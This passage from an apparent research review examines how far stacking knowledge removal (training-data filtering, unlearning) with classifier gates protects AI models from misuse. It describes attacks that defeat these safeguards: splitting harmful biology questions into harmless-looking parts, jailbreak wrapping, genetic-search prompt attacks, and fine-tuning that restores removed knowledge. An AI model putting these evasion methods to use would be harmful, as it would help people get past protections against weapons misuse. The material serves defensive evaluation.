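Filtering might also make jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy more. Across the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. A filtered model would have to work out facts that an ordinary model remembers, so disguising a request could lower its accuracy further. This is a guess, because neither of these two studies tested a model with knowledge removed. The nearest evidence concerns unlearning. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that optimised text could make an unlearned model talk fluently about hazardous biology again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

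Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in safety cases unless they have measured it for the particular model, attack and task. The tax may be larger for whole projects than for quiz questions. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, the average loss was 40%.

### Innocent parts of a harmful plan

A gate that checks each request separately can miss a harmful plan made up of requests that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this with 50 harmful biology questions. A weak model without safeguards broke each question into harmless-looking ones, put them to a stronger model and assembled an answer from the replies. Asking GPT-5 the original questions produced the right answer 1.3% of the time. Splitting them raised this to 45–51%, though some of the right answers must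 have been lucky guesses because the questions were multiple choice.

Parts of harmful questions were hard to distinguish from parts of permitted ones. An openly available classifier gave the part from the harmful question a higher danger score only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. For jailbreaks, the figure was 71%. Training the classifier on examples raised the figures to 76% for question parts and 89% for jailbreaks.

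A better classifier of single requests cannot solve the problem, because honest users send the same requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 91 tasks that models refuse and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. They tested ten ways of monitoring requests together, allowing each monitor to block at most 1% of the harmless requests. Every monitor either let the attacks through or blocked too much harmless traffic. This result assumes that attackers can use accounts that the service cannot link. Monitoring helps more when the service can link them. Brown and colleagues had a larger classifier review each user's most suspicious requests together, and its score on the same scale rose from 71% to 86%.

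Neither study used a model with knowledge removed. In principle, filtering covers part of the gate's weakness. If a plan needs a hazardous fact that the model never learned, someone must ask for that fact, and the model can't supply it however the question is worded. Unlearning offers the same protection only if innocently worded questions don't draw out hazardous knowledge that remains in the model.

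If every part of the plan is ordinary laboratory practice, however, the filter will have kept all of it and both safeguards fail. Barez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack built from basic programming concepts. Removing knowledge may therefore be less effective against cyberattacks split into parts than against biological plans that depend on rare facts.

### When the attacker has to supply the knowledge

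Filtered models can use hazardous text they are given, as the open-book tests showed, but that text must also pass through the gate. A dangerous passage should be easier to recognise than the purpose behind a short question. In the earlier example, 300 of every 1,000 harmful requests came with the missing knowledge attached, and 15 of them got past a gate that missed 5%. If the attached text reduced the gate's miss rate to 1%, three would get through.

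Attached documents could also make the gate miss more requests. Wintermute and colleagues found that commercial gates reacted to alarming words and often missed hazards in attached files that looked routine. If attachments raised the miss rate to 40%, 120 of the 300 requests would succeed. A developer can measure the effect by sending the gate the same requests with and without the documents.

Removing knowledge from a model can add protection even when the gate is good enough to catch knowledge supplied by an attacker. The attacker must find the right document, understand it well enough to choose it, and submit it through the gate, and a novice might fail at any of these steps. Removal would be pointless if the gate could catch requests to an unfiltered model as easily as it catches supplied knowledge.

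A model with search tools can fetch the document itself. A gate that checks only the user's messages and the final answer would miss the fetched text, so it would have to check search results too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that a closed model can access only when serving trusted users. The developer could then withhold the knowledge from everyone else, which is impossible once it is in the weights.

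### Changing the model or taking it away

Fine-tuning is the most damaging attack on unlearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the test questions restored most of the hazardous knowledge. Filtering the training data takes far longer to reverse, and Glarou and Jaggi's method takes even longer. Their one-billion-parameter model had to be trained on over 20 times as much medical text as an ordinary filtered model to match an unfiltered one.

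*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) protects knowledge removal during fine-tuning by collecting hazardous knowledge in separate modules. The developer fine-tunes the complete model, then takes out those modules, and most of what they learned, before delivering it. After the same ordinary fine-tuning, most of the removal remained intact in the delivered model, while models with standard unlearning lost most of theirs. This method works when the developer runs the fine-tuning, so it suits a commercial service better than a model with public weights.

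When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's machines, the gate stays in place but may work less well. Fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads, and a customer might also train the model to answer in a form that a text classifier does not recognise. A single fine-tuning run could weaken both the gate and the knowledge removal, perhaps by accident, so the developer would have to test both again on each fine-tuned model.

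The gate fails on every request from an attacker who has the weights, so a correlation between gate failures and removal failures can't add to the risk from that attacker. The failures do become correlated when a developer pools these attackers with users of the monitored service. People with the weights face no gate and can fine-tune as much as they like, so removal also fails most often for them.

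### One definition of hazard for both safeguards

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP for both their filter and their tests. Its questions cover six areas, including research on viral vectors and the genetic engineering of viruses. They were open about choosing this target and did not try to decide exactly what a model should not know. Text about a hazard outside the six areas could have passed through the filter without affecting the test results, and requests about that hazard could also pass a gate built from the same list.

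A small omission from the definition can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 harmful requests concern a topic missing from the definition. Removal fails on 90% of them and the gate on 70%, so about 19 get through. On the other 970, removal fails on 17.8% and the gate on 3%, so about five get through. Overall, removal fails on 20% of requests and the gate on 5%. Multiplying those rates gives 10 successful requests, but the actual total is about 24, even though the correlation between the two safeguards' failures (φ) is only about 0.16.

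If the test questions also leave out the topic, the measured failure rates would be 17.8% and 3%. Multiplying them would give a joint failure rate of about 0.5%, but the true rate is 2.4%.

The two safeguards may still partly cover a topic missing from their definitions, because a broad word list removes many documents on neighbouring topics and a classifier can recognise hazards that resemble its training examples. Different specialists could write the definitions for the filter and the gate from the start. They would probably all include the famous weapons, but they might not omit the same obscure ones.

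### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Even with a complete list of topics, developers would still have to decide how to handle knowledge that helps both vaccine researchers and attackers. They filter documents before anyone has asked a question, and the gate has access to the question but usually not its purpose. Rathi and Radford cite evidence that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also removes harmless text. A developer who wants to keep a model useful to biologists will be tempted to keep such documents in the training data and to loosen the gate so that it refuses fewer biologists. Both safeguards would then be weakest on the same material, even if separate teams built them from separate lists.

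Removing this knowledge can weaken a gate. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise them. Tests on Rathi and Radford's filtered models suggest that the risk is greatest for a probe. A developer can reduce this risk by using a separate classifier as the gate and training it on some of the text filtered out of the main model's training data.

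## What tests of stacked safeguards have found

Testing an attack on two safeguards at once is the surest way to learn whether it gets past both, but no published study appears to have done this with knowledge removal and a separate classifier gate. The closest experiments combined two safeguards inside one model, put up to seven safeguards around a model, or checked the actions that AI agents proposed.

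### Filtering with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to some of their filtered models. They trained small sets of extra weights at six depths in each model, using a collection of hazardous text and a collection of harmless text. The training pushes the model's activations on hazardous text at right angles to their original direction, which should leave the rest of the model with nothing usable, while keeping its activations on harmless text close to what they were. In a tougher version, they also disturbed the activations during training in ways that draw out hazardous answers, so that the model learned to withstand this.

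Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses, and together they covered most of them.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved example questions in the prompt | Partly holds | Holds better | Holds |
| A passage containing the answer | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Interference with the activations | Weak on multiple choice | Weaker when options appear separately | Holds better than either |
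| Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Weakens slowly | Fails quickly | Perhaps slightly better than filtering |
| Fine-tuning plus a passage containing the answer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The attack in the last row defeated every model tested. Fine-tuning probably undid the circuit breaking, and the passage then supplied the knowledge that the filter had kept out. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model and must already have the right paper. Someone who can only send prompts can supply the passage but can't fine-tune the model, and the two safeguards together held up against the passage alone.

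Circuit breaking changes the model itself, so this experiment did not include a separate gate. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can tamper with both safeguards, whereas fine-tuning cannot remove a gate that runs as a separate program. But a gate has weaknesses that circuit breaking may not share, such as missing disguised text that the model can understand. The results show that two imperfect safeguards can compensate for each other, at least on quizzes. O'Brien and colleagues reported average quiz scores, so their results don't show how often both safeguards failed on the same question.

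Adding another safeguard does not always help. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their filtered models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers, once with errors that a non-expert would miss and once with much cruder changes. Models trained on the rewritten papers seemed slightly slower to learn the real material later, but they often scored higher on the hazardous questions than models that had only been filtered. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

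*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a more successful combination. It tested a method that makes a model resist later fine-tuning, and found that a weaker setting was enough if the model had already been through unlearning. Both safeguards are also inside the model.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* combines a gate and unlearning into a single safeguard. The gate checks each question and, if it detects a forbidden topic, alters the model's activations for that answer. Wrapping forbidden questions in seven kinds of jailbreak reduced the share that the gate detected from 86% to 74%. The unmodified model answers any question that the gate misses, so it would be a mistake to multiply the gate's failure rate by the unlearning's.

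### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, directly measured how safeguards fail together. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and tried to get the model to help with 100 harmful requests. They chose a weakly protected model because they couldn't study joint failures if the safeguards never failed.

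Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack was a genetic search. It wraps a request in sentences from a stock of 30, keeps the versions that work best and recombines them for 30 generations. The search takes account of the safeguard it faces. In their second attack, another language model reads the reply and rewrites the prompt. The genetic search typically tried 720 prompts for each request, and the rewriting attack tried 24. They ran each attack three times, which gave 300 attempts against each safeguard.

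| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Standing instruction | Tells the model to refuse harmful requests | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Anomaly check | Looks for odd text, without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
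| Middle probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Vote | Answers four altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | A separate language model that judges prompts and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the genetic search. The rewriting attack got past the guard model more than six times as often as the genetic search did, with a thirtieth of the effort. The genetic search's stock sentences look like a jailbreak to the guard model, but the model used in the rewriting attack can reword the request itself until it seems harmless. The standing instruction did not help against the genetic search but was the strongest safeguard against the rewriting attack, so a developer who had tried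 only one of these attacks would have picked the wrong safeguard for the other.

### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements that are easy to confuse. Here, a request is what the attacker wants, and a prompt is the exact text the attacker sends.

- **Same request:** The tester attacks each safeguard separately, with prompts designed to beat it, and checks whether the same requests succeed against both.
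- **Same prompt:** Both safeguards receive identical text. The formula that gives joint failure from two rates and φ assumes this.
- **Whole stack:** The attacker works against all the safeguards at once, as a real attacker would have to.

Testing each safeguard separately cannot replace testing them together, because a request can succeed against each one even if no single prompt defeats both. For example, a fluent prompt might pass the likelihood filter but not the guard model, while a different prompt for the same request passes the guard model but not the filter.

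Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the results of pairs of safeguards on the same requests. For the 15 pairs that left out the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These values are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because repeated runs of the genetic search with no safeguard in place had an average φ of 0.620 with each other. The highest φ for a pair of safeguards was only 0.026 above that average, well within the variation between runs.

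Most of the correlation arose because some requests were much easier than others. After the researchers controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ for these pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. This effect of difficulty broadly fits Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs.

The correlation still matters, because if some requests easily get past every safeguard, multiplying the failure rates underestimates how often all the safeguards fail together, whatever made those requests easy. The comparison also provides little evidence about strong safeguards. Most of these six hardly affected the genetic search, so comparing two of them was almost the same as comparing two attacks on an unprotected model. Pairs that included the guard model had a φ of 0.11 or less, but mainly because the guard model failed too rarely for much of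 a pattern to appear.

The same-prompt test also produced a misleading φ of 1 between the likelihood filter and the early probe on 800 attack prompts, because neither safeguard blocked any of them. The researchers could tell this only because they had also sent the prompts to the unprotected model, which gave exactly the same results.

A safeguard can also block many attacks while preventing few that would have succeeded. On Llama 2, another open model from 2023 that refuses harmful requests more readily, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. Yet the attacks succeeded on almost the same prompts as with no safeguard (φ = 0.965), because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A gate in front of a model with knowledge removed could similarly seem effective if it mostly blocked questions the model could no longer answer.

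### What got through the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the genetic search against complete stacks on Vicuna. The table compares the results with two predictions. The first is the product of the safeguards' individual attack success rates from the earlier table. The second is the number of requests that succeeded against every safeguard when each was tested separately.

| Stack | Multiplied rates | Overlap of separate tests | Measured | Best safeguard alone |
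|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and standing instruction | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly check and vote | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Multiplying the individual miss rates of six weak safeguards predicts that together they would stop 86% of attacks, but they stopped only 43%. The best of the six stopped 35% on its own. No pair stopped more attacks than its better member did alone. When the guard model was included as a seventh safeguard, it was so effective against this attack that the test could not show whether the other six added anything.

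The overlap of separate tests was a closer estimate, but it was also too low for every stack without the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards affecting one another when they run together, but random variation between attack runs could explain much of it. With no safeguard, the genetic search succeeded on 74% of requests, and the correlation (φ) between the outcomes of two runs was 0.62, which implies that both runs would succeed on about 67% of requests. That is about seven points below the success rate of one run, and the gaps for the four pairs were between seven and nine points.

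The same thing could happen if one red team attacked a model after knowledge removal and another attacked a gate. Some requests would fail against one safeguard only because that team was unlucky. Evaluators who counted only the requests that succeeded against both safeguards would class these as safe, even though an attacker could retry them on the real system.

The results for Llama 2 were similar where there were enough successful attacks to compare. The six safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 1.3% predicted from the overlap and 5.3% for the best one alone. All seven together let through none of 300 attacks. With so few successful attacks, φ varied too much between runs to be useful. After two runs, no pair of safeguards seemed more closely related than repeated attacks on the bare model, but this no longer held after the third run.

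The full stack also refused most of the harmless prompts it was tested on. With Vicuna as the underlying model, it refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts. At least one safeguard had refused 60 of these when tested alone, but none had refused the other 23. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398. Both sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Even so, a safety case that reports how many attacks a stack stops should also report how many harmless prompts the same stack refuses.

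The automatic grader also gave no grade to 240 of about 8,000 answers, often because the attack had worked. A second grader classified 167 of the 240 as successful attacks. Counting all ungraded answers as failed attacks would have understated the genetic search's success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most safeguards.

None of the seven safeguards removes knowledge, and both models are small and old, so the percentages do not carry over to a commercial system. But a commercial system can be tested the same way, by running the attack several times, including an unprotected model, and testing the stack as a whole.

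### Fixed rules and AI judges

Safeguards that work in very different ways may share fewer failures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on gates for AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other software. The gates check each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. One gate used 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in the text. The others were AI judges, which are general chat models that read the action and give a verdict. Yang ran the gates on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block.

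| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Expected to get past both | Actually got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught only about half of the first one's misses. The rules caught nearly 90% of those misses, although on their own they were slightly less accurate than the judge. Using a judge from a different company made little difference. Yang collected verdicts from a fifth judge, made by DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as they did between judges from the same company.

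To compare stacks, Yang expresses each one as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would give the joint failure rate the stack actually has, if each layer had the stack's typical failure rate:

equivalent layers = log(joint failure rate) ÷ log(typical failure rate)

For two layers, the typical rate is the square root of the product of their failure rates. The two judges in the table were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules combined with a judge to about 2.1. The value above 2 means the rules and the judge failed together slightly less often than independent layers would.

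The value can exceed 1 even when the weaker layer adds nothing. Suppose knowledge removal fails on 20% of requests and the gate on 5%, giving a typical rate of 10%. If the failures were independent, both layers would fail on 1% of requests, which counts as 2 layers. If removal stopped nothing that the gate missed, both would fail on 5%, which still counts as 1.3 layers. Yang therefore reports this minimum next to each result. For the two judges, the minimum was almost exactly 1, so the second judge did add some protection.

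A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Yang added a set of rules about cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions sent for human review as misses. Alongside three judges, the new rules caught nothing extra, because the judges already caught the same actions. Better knowledge removal could also add nothing to a stack if it improved only on famous weapons that the gate already recognised.

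The result can also depend on whether actions sent for human review count as caught. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. Yang found that this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. A developer whose gate refers doubtful requests to staff would need evidence about what the staff do with them.

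The good result for combining the rules with a judge is uncertain. Only seven actions got past both, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang reports finding no link between their failures, but does not conclude that they are independent. The team behind the rules also built the test actions, and had added rules after earlier misses. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a newer set about cloud services. Every gate missed more than half of another team's set of risky commands, and the overlap between the rules' and judges' failures was about halfway between the level expected if they failed independently and the maximum possible.

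Most importantly, nobody was trying to get past these gates. The tests used a fixed list of actions, and an attacker who knew the rules could write a command that matches none of them, leaving the judge as the only protection. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can defeat a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

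Cunningham and colleagues found that pairing a probe with a classifier worked better than pairing two classifiers, which also favours mixing different kinds of safeguard. Knowledge removal and a classifier gate differ even more than a probe and a classifier do, so there is reason to hope that they share few failures. But this is only an analogy, and both could still fail if their definitions of hazard share a gap.

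### Studies that come close

Switching off a safeguard can show what it adds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with defences against attacks that try to make a model reveal a secret. With every defence in place, none of 5,000 attacks caused a leak. Without the filter that checks the model's output, 23 did. But there were also no leaks with the filter alone, so the test could not show whether the other defences added anything to it. A test of knowledge removal combined with a classifier gate would have the same problem if the gate alone stopped every attack.

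*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares combinations of defences at different stages of a system, and chooses among them by how many attacks succeed, how useful the model remains and how much memory the defences need. This can identify a good stack, but as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, it does not measure how the failures of the individual defences are related.

*A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that filters scientific papers, trains a model to refuse harmful requests and checks the model's prompts and answers. The three versions of the filter removed 0.5%, 21% and 70% of a collection of coronavirus papers. But Meng and Zhang never trained a model on the remaining papers, so the filter had no effect on what their model knew. The study therefore did not test knowledge removal combined with a classifier gate. The reported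 fall in attack success, from 59.7% to 3.0%, came from refusal training.

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) uses a separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, to grade an unlearned model's answers rather than to block unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4 rated one answer as safe that all three human judges considered unsafe. If a developer used the same classifier as both gate and grader, every answer that passed the gate would count as harmless, so the test would never record a case where both safeguards failed.

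*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of unlearning for computer security, treats unlearning as one layer of a larger defence. It finds that the field also lacks tests against attackers who know which unlearning method the developer used and adapt to it. Testing with a fixed list of prompts is a poor substitute, because a capable attacker would soon run through the list and try something else.

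### The missing two-by-two experiment

An experiment with four systems could supply the missing evidence. It would test the original model and a version with knowledge removed, each with the gate off and with the gate on. If the knowledge is removed by filtering, the two models should differ only in their training text. If it is removed by unlearning, the original is the model before unlearning. All four would receive the same harmful requests. Graders who did not know which system had produced an answer would judge every answer by one fixed standard, set by what the original model can do.

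Here are invented results for 1,000 requests, showing how many gave the attacker useful help:

| | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 800 | 40 |
| Model with knowledge removed | 160 | 8 if the failures are independent |

The original model with no gate helps with 800 requests. It still helps with 160 of those (20%) with removal alone, and with 40 (5%) with the gate alone. If the two safeguards fail independently on these 800 requests, the model should help with 1%, or eight, when both are used. If it helped with 20, removal would have halved the number that succeed despite the gate, but its benefit would be smaller than multiplying the two rates predicts. If it helped with 40, removal would have added nothing to the gate.

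The calculation should exclude the 200 requests that fail even without safeguards. Including them would count them as blocked by both safeguards, which would lower the safeguards' failure rates to 16% and 4%. Multiplying those rates would predict about six successes instead of eight.

The tester has to run the fourth system because they cannot infer its result from the other three. Removing knowledge changes the model's answers, so a gate that classifies answers may respond differently. If the gate is a probe, removal may also have changed the activations it reads. Either change could make the gate better or worse.

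Testing with a fixed set of prompts would show how often the safeguards fail on the same text. Skilled attackers should then spend equal time on each of the four systems, learning from every refusal. Repeating their attacks would show how much of the difference between systems is due to chance. At least one group of attackers should supply the missing knowledge in their prompts, since filtering is known to be weak against this, and another should look for wording that gets past the gate. If a service offers fine-tuning, the tester would have to repeat the experiment on fine-tuned models.

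The number of requests limits what the experiment can prove. If eight of the 800 succeeded against both safeguards, the true joint failure rate would probably be between 0.4% and 2%. That range would rule out the 5% expected if removal added nothing, but it would not confirm that multiplying the two safeguards' failure rates gives exactly the right joint rate. If none succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. These ranges apply only to requests like those in the test.

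Outside researchers could run a small version now, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models. But even the unfiltered model is weak, and it might help with so few realistic requests that either safeguard would have little to prevent. Researchers could instead use a harmless subject such as medicine, as Rathi and Radford did, and train a gate to block medical questions. They could then avoid handling dangerous material and publish everything, but a gate may recognise medical questions more easily than hazardous biology that looks routine.

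A commercial developer could test unlearning on its current model without training a new one from scratch. The result would not apply to filtering, because rewording and fine-tuning affect the two differently. Testing filtering would require either a second large training run or a pair of smaller models and some evidence that the result holds at full size. In either case, the developer should also send harmless biology questions to all four systems, since the two safeguards together may refuse researchers whom neither would refuse alone.

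## How AI developers have used and credited the two safeguards

AI companies' documents show which safeguards they rely on, although nobody has published the four-system experiment. The Frontier Model Forum found in July 2025 that all of its members' safety frameworks included automated monitoring of prompts and answers, while only some mentioned data filtering or unlearning. It did not say which combination works best. Anthropic has tried filtering and has publicly explained why it relies on a gate instead.

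### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch at Anthropic in 2025. In each pair, one model learned from the full training text and the other from text that a classifier had cleared of harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with documents added to keep the total number the same. For medium-sized models, filtering lowered the score on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the margin above guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. No test of harmless abilities showed a significant drop.

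After filtering, two-thirds of the lead remained. If quiz scores could be used as failure rates, removal would fail on 67% of the requests that the unfiltered model could answer. Adding a gate that misses 5% would reduce this to 3.3% if the two safeguards failed independently, compared with 1% in the joined argument. Chen and colleagues left open how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning or prompting could restore.

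Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on synthetic documents but filter real training data poorly. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the classifiers they compared on synthetic documents. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training text differs too much from the synthetic documents. A safety case that gave only the filter's accuracy would therefore leave out the result that matters, which is how the model scores after filtering.

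Chen and colleagues chose a "constitutional classifier" as their filter, the kind that Sharma and colleagues used for Anthropic's gate. Chen and colleagues refer readers to the paper on the gate for an example of the written rules behind such a classifier. So the worry that both safeguards could rely on a single definition of hazard applies in practice.

### Why Anthropic preferred the gate

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X the company's thinking about filtering training data. Wei accepted that filtering has an unusual advantage, because jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if a model knows little about a dangerous topic. But removing only the text directly about chemical and biological weapons had made little difference to what the models could do in those fields, and broader filtering had given mixed results. Wei thought more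 research could have improved those results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists.

Wei also expected filtering to weaken as models do more research with tools and rely less on knowledge from training. Anthropic had tried to filter for this too, but didn't get enough assurance. Classifiers seemed to offer strong protection, and the company could update them after a new jailbreak or adapt them to another threat. Wei limited this conclusion to chemical and biological weapons, and thought filtering might still suit subjects with few legitimate uses.

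The statement contains no figures, so it is hard to check. It sounds more negative than the 2025 report, but the two may be compatible. A fall of 2.9 points is respectable for an experiment, but small for a company that wants to say its model cannot help with misuse. O'Brien had earlier welcomed Anthropic's report in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* as similar to *Deep Ignorance*.

Some evidence supports the claim that developers can adjust classifier gates quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's documentation, that Anthropic's safety classifiers triggered on 5% of one benchmark, down from 42%, with little change in measures of resistance to attack. A company could not correct a training-data filter that fast, because it would have to retrain the model.

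Wei's statement has limited bearing on the joined argument, mainly because Wei seems to have judged whether filtering could support the safety claim by itself. A participant in the online discussion that followed similarly said that the aim had been to keep models below ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards. In the joined argument, removal only has to stop some of what the gate misses, so a filter that removes a third of the hazardous knowledge could fail Wei's test and still be worth having behind a gate. Wei's statement is not evidence for or against using a filter this way.

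The same participant claimed, without a source, that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons data out of Claude Opus 4's training text. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model confirms that the company could not rule out ASL-3 uplift and released it with ASL-3 safeguards. This could have happened with weak filtering or with none, so the claim remains unconfirmed. If it is true, Opus 4 was a commercial model with both safeguards, and Anthropic still needed the ASL-3 safeguards despite the filtering.

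### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity. O'Brien was glad that Anthropic had shared its experience but thought it too limited to settle the matter. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages, and whether it had trained filtered models for this purpose or extrapolated from simpler experiments. O'Brien also asked whether its tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks that experts had designed for AI agents.

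The choice of replacement text affects how much filtering harms a model's scientific knowledge. O'Brien's team replaced hazardous documents with extra text about general biology, which prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. A company that used unrelated text instead might blame filtering for damage that a better replacement would have avoided.

It is also unclear how filtering would work at commercial scale. Rathi and Radford found it more effective in larger models, but the models they tested were tiny by commercial standards. O'Brien wanted a proper study of the effect of size and said that a lack of computing power had delayed it. Another participant estimated that training a model with six billion parameters on 500 billion tokens would cost about $20,000. At that price, outside researchers could afford both models for a small version of the four-system experiment, though models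 of that size might be too weak to help with realistic requests.

### Two models instead of one

O'Brien suggested that a developer could avoid much of the conflict between safety and science by offering two models, both initially trained on the same filtered text. The general model would serve more than 99% of users and might cover biology up to the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train the second model further on the text that the filter had removed, and offer it only to people who registered in advance, such as working biologists. This arrangement suits a threat model in which most of the danger comes from the general public and most of the scientific benefit goes to a few specialists.

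An invented example shows what the developer would gain. Suppose that people make 1,000 misuse attempts, 20 of them through registered accounts, where the gate is looser and misses 30%. If everyone uses one unfiltered model and the gate misses 5% of attempts from ordinary accounts, 49 ordinary attempts and six registered ones succeed, 55 in all. If ordinary accounts instead use a filtered model on which removal fails 20% of the time, independently of the gate, about ten ordinary attempts succeed and the total falls to 16. More than a third of those come through registered accounts, so checking who registers becomes much more important. OpenAI already counts compromised trusted accounts among the cyber threats it plans for.

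The proposal addresses the objection about lost science but not the one about search tools. The developer would also have to add a round of training for every release and guard the specialist model's weights especially well. The proposal works only because a filtered model can learn the missing subject from enough good text, and an attacker with the general model's weights would restore the missing knowledge the same way.

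Developers have adopted parts of this arrangement. Through Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI gives approved organisations riskier biological answers from its mainline models. OpenAI also has a separate life-sciences model, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes trust-based access among the safeguards. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards. O'Brien's proposal would add a general model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. When the public and approved users share one model, anyone who gets past the public gate can access all of its knowledge.

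O'Brien also pointed out that this debate arises only for closed models. Even if Wei is right about Claude, the conclusion does not extend to a model with public weights, because its developer has no classifier gate to choose over knowledge removal.

### Whether a good gate makes removal redundant

Another participant in the discussion turned Wei's point about tools into a stronger argument. Even if filtering worked perfectly and removed no useful knowledge, the participant argued, an agent with web access could still find the dangerous information and reason from it. To prevent this, the developer would need a gate that catches dangerous research, or a model trained not to do it. But a developer with such a gate could put it in front of an unfiltered model, so there would be no reason to filter.

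This is correct for a gate that never fails, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. For an imperfect gate, the conclusion follows only if search can replace everything that filtering removed and the gate is no better at catching an answer the model looked up than one it remembered.

Both conditions are doubtful. When a model answers from memory, the gate can check the question, the answer and perhaps some activations. When the model searches, there are also search terms, page addresses and the text of the pages it opens to check. The table shows how many of 1,000 harmful requests would succeed under various invented assumptions, if the unfiltered model could answer all of them from memory.

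| Removal | Missing knowledge that search can supply | Gate's miss rate | Successful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not needed | 5% | 50 |
| Complete | All of it | 5% | 50 |
| Complete | All of it | 2%, because the gate also reads the pages | 20 |
| Complete | 60% | 5% | 30 |
| Complete | 60% | 2%, because the gate also reads the pages | 12 |

Removal is redundant only in the second row. The argument that it is redundant would be stronger against a developer whose gate ignored search results. If that gate missed 8% of 1,000 requests that relied on search, and search could supply everything, 80 would succeed with or without removal, because attackers can also tell an unfiltered model to search. That developer should repair the gate before spending money on filtering.

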